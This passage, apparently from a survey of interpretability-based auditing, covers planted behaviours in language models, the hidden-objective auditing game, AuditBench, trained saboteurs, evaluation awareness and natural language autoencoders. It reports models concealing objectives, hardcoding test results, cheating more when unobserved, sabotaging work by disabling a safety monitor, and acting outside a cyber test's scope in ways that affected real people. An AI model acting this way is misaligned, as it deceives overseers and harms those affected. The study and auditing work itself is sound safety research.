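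*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Misalignment training strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made normal models misbehave in up to 62 percent of answers, and steering could also return misaligned models to nearly normal rates of misbehavior. The team searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

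The normal models misbehaved once the feature was strong enough, so their later layers must already have been able to respond to it. Fine-tuning may therefore only have needed to raise the feature's activation. In the backtracking case, by contrast, steering the original model had no effect.

A feature found by studying a misaligned model might only describe the result of fine-tuning, and might not have existed beforehand. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It then tests whether these directions are sufficient for the behaviour and compares its interventions with ones that use the same number of random directions. Fixing the persona directions in advance rules out choosing directions that merely happen to fit the change.

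### Reused features or new ones

Most of these cases suggest that fine-tuning reuses what a model already has, but studies that track which components matter give a different impression. *Navigating by Old Maps* tracked circuits in two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, over ten passes through the training data. It measured how much a circuit had changed by summing the changes in each connection's causal effect. Circuits changed even for questions the model had answered perfectly before training, though usually less than for tasks it did badly. Attention parts usually changed more than MLP parts.

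Some of this movement may be measurement error, since two circuits extracted from the same model can look quite different. When the researchers extracted circuits twice from the same checkpoint, using a different fifth of the data each time, the rank correlation between the circuits' attention parts ranged from about 0.45 to 0.85 across the tasks in one comparison.

A training experiment in the same study is better evidence that fine-tuning changes which components are important. The researchers located 800 components that were important before fine-tuning and trained only those. The model did no better than when they trained 800 components chosen at random. It did considerably better when they trained components that were important after a full fine-tuning run.

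Chen and colleagues, who derived the two-term formula above, compared the most important parts of Mistral-7B before and after full fine-tuning on four simple tasks with one-token answers. Of the top 50 single weights after fine-tuning (which they call "neurons", a word most researchers use for MLP units), only 20 to 26 percent had been in the top 50 before. For whole weight matrices, the overlap was 18 to 24 percent. Their prediction method, which extrapolates from a very short training run on 1 percent of the data, raised the overlap for single weights to only 30 to 34 percent.

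These low overlaps probably exaggerate the change. In a separate analysis of their predicted rankings, Chen and colleagues found that the top ten matrices accounted for nearly 90 percent of the total effect. If the measured effects are distributed similarly, the other 40 parts in the top 50 have small effects, and their order can easily change.

Overlap can also be low when fine-tuning has created no new features, because a weight can become important without changing if other parts of the model start to use it. In the entity-tracking study, the arithmetic models used about 100 extra heads, but those heads did the same jobs as the original ones. An auditor would need to check what the components do to recognize this as reuse, because counting them alone would suggest a large change.

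Theory shows that fine-tuning can learn a feature that is truly new. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, consider a small network whose output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m+1} a_i \max(0,\, w_i^\top x) .$$

The network has already learned $m$ of the $m+1$ features it needs during pretraining, so those vectors $w_i$ are correct. The last vector starts random and very short. During fine-tuning, the output weights $a_i$ adapt much faster than the vectors. A vector turns at a speed proportional to $1/\lVert w_i\rVert^2$, so one a tenth as long turns a hundred times as fast under the same pull. In the limit, the short vector turns to the missing feature while the others stay where they are. The number of examples needed grows only with the dimension of the input, not with the number of features the network already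 has. A network that starts from random weights can't learn the task from that many examples.

In this model, each output weight is the output's sensitivity to one feature. The weights for the old features first change to make up for the missing feature, and return to their correct values only as the network learns it. If real models behave similarly, an auditor who tests a checkpoint midway through training could find changes in how the model uses old features that disappear by the end.

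Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, show that the balance between old and new features depends on the size of the initial weights. They study an even simpler network, which is linear and gives each input dimension its own weight. When several solutions fit the fine-tuning data equally well, training picks the one with the lowest total cost. For a small weight $z$ on feature $j$, their formula gives a cost of about $z^2/(2\kappa_j)$, where

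$$\kappa_j = 2c(1+\lambda)\Big(1+\sqrt{1+(\beta_j/c)^2}\Big) + \gamma^2 .$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the weight that pretraining gave the feature, $c$ is the overall size of the weights before pretraining, $\lambda$ compares the sizes of the first and second layers, and $\gamma$ is the size of the output weights at the start of fine-tuning. With $c = 0.01$ and $\lambda = \gamma = 0$, a feature with a pretrained weight of 1 has $\kappa_j \approx 2.02$, while an unused feature has $\kappa_j = 0.04$. The penalty on a small weight is about 50 times smaller for the old feature, so fine-tuning strongly favours reuse. With $\gamma = 10$, the two penalties differ by only 2 percent, and the preference for old features almost disappears.

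Smaller initial weights in the earlier layer let the network both reuse and refine features. Anguita and colleagues found that the same settings affected generalisation in larger networks, including image classifiers and transformers trained on modular arithmetic. Neither theory covers large language models, so the two theories show what fine-tuning can do but not how often it does it.

An auditor can investigate a feature by checking whether the original model's activations already contain the feature's direction and whether adding it changes that model's behaviour. If the feature matters in the tuned model, different results suggest different explanations for why it does.

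| Direction present in the original | Adding it changes the original's behaviour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning changed how strongly or when an existing feature fires, as with personas |
| Yes | No | Later layers learned to respond to an existing feature, as with backtracking |
| No | Yes | The model learned to produce a signal that its later layers could already use |
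| No | No | The feature may be new |

The hardest result to establish is that fine-tuning created a new feature. The direction might appear in the original model only on inputs that the auditor didn't try, or the original might represent the same concept in a rotated direction. A steering test can also fail because the steering strength was wrong or the metric was too coarse. Before calling a feature new, the auditor should therefore try a wider range of text, search for the concept separately in the original model, and repeat the steering test at several strengths.

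The changes in circuits also affect which features to test. If the company reuses the list of gender features from its audit of the original hiring model, it may miss features that the model started using during fine-tuning. If it searches only the tuned model, it may miss features that the model has stopped using. The auditor should search both versions, combine the two lists, and ablate every feature on the combined list in both models.

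## Scoring audits on models with planted behaviours

An account of a model's features can pass every control and still be wrong, and researchers seldom have a known answer to check it against when the model is a released one. They therefore test auditing methods on models in which they have planted a behaviour. Suppose they train a hiring model to prefer applicants who played rugby, and an auditor reports that it prefers men. The researchers know that the preference for men is a side effect of the preference for rugby players, so they can tell that the auditor missed the cause. If the model had learned the same preference from a company's own records, the error would probably have gone unnoticed.

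Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, a term from biology. They usually make one by fine-tuning an existing chat model on a narrow dataset. The dataset can consist of conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour (transcript distillation) or invented articles and reports that describe it (synthetic document fine-tuning). When asked about the behaviour, many of these models generate answers that confirm it, so researchers often train them further to generate denials.

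A complete test measures whether the auditor notices a problem, whether they name the right cause, how often they flag a clean model and how much work the audit takes. Most models may be clean, so false alarms can outnumber correct findings, as they do with features for rare concepts. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden behaviour. If an audit flags 90 percent of those models and 20 percent of the rest, about four in five of the flagged models are clean.

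### Trojans in image classifiers

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, using an image classifier with 12 planted trojans. A trojan is a trigger that makes a network give a particular wrong answer. Some triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network label any image a bullfrog. Others were visual styles, such as wood grain, or everyday objects, such as a fork. For the patches and styles, the researchers altered only about one training image in 3,000.

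They then tested nine feature-synthesis methods, which construct images that push the network towards a chosen output. An auditor can use these methods without an image containing the trigger. For each method, 100 people viewed the images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5 percent. People chose correctly no more than half the time with any single method, and none of the methods generally worked for style triggers.

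Images built to activate internal neurons linked to the wrong answer were less useful than images built to activate the output itself. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision. Even on images that contained the trigger, most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector. Real flaws may be even harder to find, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association.

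### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set human auditors a similar test with a language model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers trained a version of Claude to get high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training. They taught it 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

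Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

Access mattered, but the game doesn't show which kind, because the three successful teams had both the weights and the data. The training documents described the biases in plain text, so a team might have found the objective by searching them, without examining the model's activations.

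Dictionary features did contribute. VentureBeat reports that researchers found features that were active when the model was considering its objective, even on innocuous requests. But *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dictionary's training text included the documents about the biases. An outside auditor would lack this advantage.

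Another successful technique did not require access to the model's internals. Researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. These messages sometimes revealed the objective, because the concealment training had covered only the assistant's role.

The replication used Llama 3.3 70B and a public dictionary trained on the original model. After concealment training, the model confessed very rarely, if at all, under automated questioning or the user-message technique. However, one dictionary feature fired where the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. It also fired on the training documents about the biases. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical text, such as chemistry, so an auditor would have learned little from its old label. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the objective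 and found the feature by searching prompts from the model's own training data. They say it is unclear whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

### Auditing agents

Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that knows the answer can't play again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave the game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13 percent of runs. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to winning. The agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model, because the researchers had also used this game to develop it.

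Anthropic built two more agents for other parts of an audit. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88 percent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other holds hundreds of probing conversations. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### AuditBench

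Tests on a single model can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour, transcript distillation and synthetic documents, and two methods to train the models not to confess. Each combination gave a separate model, for a total of 56.

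The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers gave the agent one tool at a time in addition to ordinary chat, and ran it 16 times on each model. The table gives some of the overall success rates.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success (%) |
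|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| Batches of contexts in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2 |
| Batches of answers with the first words supplied | 51.6 |
| Summaries of conversations held by an automated tester | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. In each, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, its success rate fell to about 35 percent, no better than with ordinary chat. Much of the gain therefore came from trying many prompts.

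The five internal tools were a dictionary, two steering vectors, activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations) and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into likely output words. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models trained with synthetic documents and the weaker of the two concealment methods, the average success rate rose from 40.2 percent with chat alone to 46.9 percent with an internal tool. Honesty steering lowered success by 11 points on these models, while the other four tools averaged about 51 percent. On models trained with transcripts and the same concealment method, internal tools changed the average by less than a point. After the stronger concealment training, they lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and by 3.8 points on transcript-trained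 ones.

The dictionary helped little on any type of model, although it made a difference for the document-trained model that opposed AI regulation. Chat alone succeeded in one of 16 runs on that model, and adding the dictionary raised this to eight. The dictionary showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about specific laws. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and the batches of raw text in 15.

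More often, the agent had useful evidence but did not identify the behaviour, a failure Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The dictionary showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Tools can also waste the agent's time. Honesty steering often made models claim misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

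The benchmark provides little information about false alarms. An agent can get nine of its ten guesses wrong and still succeed, and common guesses such as flattery may sometimes be right by luck. Running the same agent on the unmodified Llama model would show how often its ten guesses include each behaviour when no one has planted it.

### An audit with clean models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included benign models in a blind test. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor, and added two benign versions. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts across about 700 scenarios. A researcher then had two hours to classify all five models.

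He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model. The automated report and scores alone would have caught only one saboteur. The transcripts contained clear examples from the other two, but the scores obscured them by averaging over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

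Two clean models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, because a method that wrongly flags half of all clean models would still pass both of them a quarter of the time. Treutlein and colleagues also did not train the saboteurs to hide, so the test was easier than the hidden-objective game. The test used no internal tools, but evaluations of those tools need this kind of comparison.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

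Planted behaviours may be too easy to find from the inside. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At a middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five token positions:

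$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h'_{ij} - h_{ij}\big),$$

where $i$ is the passage and $j$ the position.

They decoded the average difference into words and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the decoded words included "culinary", and steering made the model bring up cakes when it was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. Across 33 models with planted behaviours and 1 to 32 billion parameters, between 20 and 80 percent of the top decoded words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of behaviour and the model.

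The researchers then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and graded its description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad subject, while 4 or more required specific details.

| Information available to the agent | Grade of 2 or more (% of models) | Grade of 4 or more (% of models) |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, no questions to the models | 82 | 24 |
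| Traces and 5 questions | 91 | 30 |
| No traces, 50 questions | 39 | 1 |

The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by expecting cakes everywhere. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the trace with the original model's:

$$\tilde h' = h' - \big(u^\top (h' - h)\big)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{\bar\delta_j}{\lVert\bar\delta_j\rVert} .$$

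This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, as overfitting would imply. The web text result for Gemma was unclear, because swapping in the original model's values along other directions also disrupted Gemma.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakens the traces. Adding 4,000 web passages to 40,000 fine-tuning documents reduced the traces substantially, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. The mixture can also weaken the planted behaviour. In a small Llama model, adding 4,000 passages reduced the traces to the level of the baselines, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

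Broad chat training left little or no trace, so an auditor who finds nothing in a chat model with this method has learned very little. Models adapted to a particular domain fell in between, with weaker traces that were still partly detectable. The hiring model would probably belong to this group. Its traces might reveal that the company trained it on job applications, which the company already knows, without revealing a preference for men.

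Other successes on planted models need the same caution. The objectives that Wu and Che's atlas recovered, for example, also came from narrow fine-tuning.

### The training method changes the score

Even when two models show the same behaviour equally often, one can be much easier to audit. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless behaviours in models of about 1 billion parameters: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each behaviour with seven training methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. Activation oracles, steering and two ways of decoding activations into words still revealed the behaviour much better in some models than in others. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the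 behaviour, the tool and the model.

The most realistic of the seven methods altered part of the preference data from the model's original training, so the model learned the behaviour along with everything else. This often made the behaviour harder to find. The behaviour was generally much harder to find in models that had learned it by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. Szablewski and colleagues also tried dictionaries but got so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results.

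Planting a behaviour can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models from another benchmark, *Pando* (2026). Each had learned a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. The models scored 86 percent as high as the original model on a conversation benchmark, and a judge could usually distinguish their reasoning from the original's. Retraining them with DPO repaired much of the damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Among 19 models from the *Lottery* study, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

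A score on planted models can therefore err in either direction, because narrow training leaves traces that a real behaviour might not, while general damage can hide what a tool would otherwise find. Wang and colleagues recommend checking each planted model for both problems and then moving its weights part of the way back towards the original's. For a LoRA correction, this means using

$$W + q\,BA, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1,$$

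with $q$ large enough to preserve the behaviour. They applied this to models with planted medical biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. It preserved the models' general abilities and natural-looking outputs better than the other training methods they compared.

### When looking inside adds something

The results for internal tools seem to conflict. In one study, traces of fine-tuning more than doubled an agent's success, but on AuditBench the best tools worked only by prompting the model. One reason is that the traces come from comparing the audited model with the original, whereas AuditBench's internal tools use only the audited model. The training data may also matter. Half of the conversations AuditBench used for transcript distillation were ordinary, and at that proportion the traces in the other study were of little use. Internal tools did help with the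 document-trained models, which had learned each behaviour from 40,000 documents about it.

The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. The agents without traces could ask up to 50 questions, but they had no tool for generating batches of raw text. On AuditBench's document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, agents with that tool alone succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs, so adding it to the baseline might have closed much of the gap.

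*Pando* makes a stricter comparison. Every agent sees the same ten decisions by a model and must predict the model's decisions on new inputs. Some agents also receive an internal tool's output for those ten decisions, so any advantage must come from the tool. *Pando* reports negative results and argues that methods which struggle with the simple rules behind these decisions are unlikely to succeed in real audits. The damage that Wang and colleagues found in these models weakens that argument somewhat, since the logit lens did better on the models that retraining repaired most.

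For now, an auditor should start with large batches of varied prompts and, where possible, a search of the training data. Internal tools are most likely to reveal more if the auditor also has the model from before a narrow fine-tune, or if prompting has found nothing and the auditor can use a feature to decide what to ask next. The auditor still has to test any hypothesis drawn from a feature against the model's behaviour.

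*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. A company can reduce this uncertainty for its own model. Before auditing the hiring model, it could alter a small share of its past hiring records to favour rugby players, fine-tune a separate copy of the model on all the records, and give the auditor that copy and an unaltered one without saying which is which. The fine-tuned copy would then learn the planted preference from hiring records, the same way it would learn a real one.

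## Feature audits of released models

Developers can run every test in a feature audit on their own models, because they have the weights, the training data and the training checkpoints. They usually publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The cases below come mainly from Anthropic, and most concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every safety evaluation and still misbehave in use.

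### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) examines how the model's internal representations changed during training. Researchers then inhibited the representations of evaluation awareness in honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer audit conversations.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, fired more often as post-training went on. Post-training turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. The Transformer news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* adds that such features were active when the model read a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail.

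To suppress this recognition, the researchers steered against dictionary features and against directions built from contrasting prompts, such as one calling a scenario fictional and another calling it real. The model then mentioned being in a test much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests "grew more salient during training and influences some of its alignment-relevant behavior".

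The researchers therefore located candidate features and tested them causally. Steering along these directions increased misbehaviour, which is good evidence that behaviour depends on them, to the extent that the increase exceeds what random directions of the same size produce. It is weaker evidence that behaviour depends on recognising a test. A direction that separates fiction from reality may also represent general suspicion, and a less suspicious model might be misled by a manipulative email whether or not it recognised a test.

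The evidence that the model's use of the features changed is weaker still, because it shows only that they fire more often. To show that behaviour came to depend more on them, researchers would also need to apply the same suppression to an early checkpoint and compare the effects.

In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Mowshowitz accepts that test recognition contributed somewhat to the model's improved safety results but doubts that it was the main cause. The model also improved in situations that could easily arise in ordinary use and that it could not have recognised as tests.

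### Turning activations into text

The Sonnet 4.5 researchers had to find features and work out what they meant. A newer method produces a description of the whole activation directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the audited model. The verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a text $t$ of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises

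$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(t)\rVert^2, \qquad t \sim V(h).$$

The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt. The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and is trained by regression. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that allow a closer reconstruction.

Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense at first because they had never received a middle-layer activation as input, so the researchers first trained both modules on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each token. After this training, the modules together explained about 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80 percent. As with a dictionary, the unexplained variance could contain the concept an auditor is looking for.

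Most of the information in the explanations seems to lie in their ordinary meaning, since paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. The training objective does not require this, and the two modules could have developed a private code instead.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of that model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. In one Russian case, "vodka" in the prompt looked like the trigger, but references to Russian appeared in the explanations before that word. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

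In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the right language and almost never any other. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English paired with answers left in the original language, and they then found such data. This strongly supports the hypothesis, although retraining without the faulty examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

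In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. A graph of dictionary features supported this interpretation. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the problem, and the model attended more strongly to its own answer than to the tool's. Deception appeared in the explanations only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers did not conclude that the model had planned to deceive.

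They also tested explanations by intervention. In a toy task, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had a smaller effect. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the effect probably came from how the model represented the reward. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public interface.

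### Measuring awareness that a model does not mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 by generating explanations for 50 random tokens of each response. An automated grader flagged the transcript if any explanation indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97 percent of the 186 explanations they graded by hand.

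Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model was aware of being tested in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned a test in any of them. The figure was 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and below 1 percent for ordinary conversations on Claude's website. It exceeded 5 percent in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

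These percentages depend on the number of tokens. If a grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, the chance of at least one false flag in 50 would be

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049 ,$$

or about 5 percent of transcripts. In a control set of 50 internal coding transcripts, the grader flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

The researchers can't observe the model's evaluation awareness directly, so they changed conditions that should affect it. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, though several differences were within noise. Steering towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. The steering check is partly circular, because steering changed every layer, including the one the verbaliser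 reads, so the explanations could mention testing only because the researchers had added that concept to the activation.

The method also missed awareness that the model had put in writing. In the blackmail test, the model's suspicion appeared more often in its own text than in the explanations. This is partly because a random sample of 50 tokens rarely includes any from the relevant sentence, but even the explanations for nearby tokens showed no sign of the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

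These results are reasonable evidence that Opus 4.6 represents some evaluations as tests. They don't show how much its behaviour depends on this.

### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the hidden-objective game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits the supposed biases of reward models. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon. Given no training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of runs with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3 percent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

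A dictionary trained on general text did not reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they found the planted documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder did not help.

The gain is real but small in practice, since the best agents without data still failed about six times in seven. The choice of layer also mattered, as autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model revealed specific biases but not the underlying objective. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, which would help agents with good tools for examining them.

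Some of the information in the explanations may also have come from the verbaliser rather than the activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had learned the same planted documents. It might detect only "chocolate in a recipe" in an activation and add the connection to reward models from what it learned in training. That may not matter to an auditor who wants to find the objective, but the text would then be poor evidence that the audited model represented the objective at that moment. A useful control would be to give the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku writing a chocolate recipe. If the explanations still mention reward-model biases, the verbaliser is adding them.

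### Fluent text that is wrong

The explanations often contain false statements about the text the model has just read, and further training did not make these rarer. For a passage about Korean royal records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Anyone can catch that error by checking the passage, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is harder to catch because there is nothing to compare it with.

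Broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and true claims were more likely to recur in explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. These three patterns were found in claims about the input text and may not hold for claims about reasoning.

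An auditor can mistake such text for the model's admission of how it reached its decision. Suppose the verbaliser's explanation at the hiring model's decision token is that the applicant is a woman and therefore a weaker candidate. This is a specific hypothesis, which the auditor should test by ablating the gender features and changing the gender in the application. A wrong dictionary label can mislead in the same way, but the feature's value is at least a simple calculation from the activation, whereas the verbaliser's text can include inferences added by the verbaliser.

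The method also takes a lot of compute. Explaining every activation in a 10,000-token transcript, at about 500 tokens per explanation, would take five million tokens, and the researchers consider full coverage of longer transcripts impractical. A probe or a dictionary needs much less compute for large-scale monitoring.

### The Mythos 5.2 transcript review

By November 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability tools to review the transcripts of its automated behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure, which appears in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with these tools examines each transcript, and a judge then scores evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readouts show no sign of it, 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or unconnected to anything the model did, and 6 or more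 means the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice or action.

| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43 |

cheema makes two criticisms. The wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common evaluation awareness is in the transcripts, and Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The second criticism is the more important. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might take a harmful action because it expects no real consequences. The 43 percent could include both, and a reader deciding how far to trust the safety results needs to know the balance.

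The judge infers the connection between awareness and behaviour from readouts and actions. Without an intervention, a score of 6 or more is therefore evidence that awareness is present, but only a hypothesis that it affects behaviour. This is easy to overlook because such a score sounds like a causal finding. The judge gave high scores more often for the newest model, but that doesn't show whether a given degree of awareness now affects behaviour more.

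One way to estimate the effect is to suppress the relevant representations and rerun the audits, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes another way, which needs no access to activations. One line was added to a honeypot prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

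The fall is large enough to make cheema's question urgent, but it comes from a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The line may also act as a hint to behave well, and telling a model about a test is different from letting it recognise one. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not a honeypot.

### From full explanations to monitoring

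In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction. It had previously aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, mainly monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on model cognition and generalisation.

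One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may soon catch fewer problems. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The other main reason is that there are more incidents to investigate. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

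To investigate why a model acted as it did on one occasion, an investigator can rerun the transcript with a feature suppressed and see whether the model's behavior changes. A model that samples its words at random might act differently on a rerun even without the edit, so the investigator should rerun the transcript many times both with and without the edit and compare the results.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 was one of the case studies that influenced the decision.

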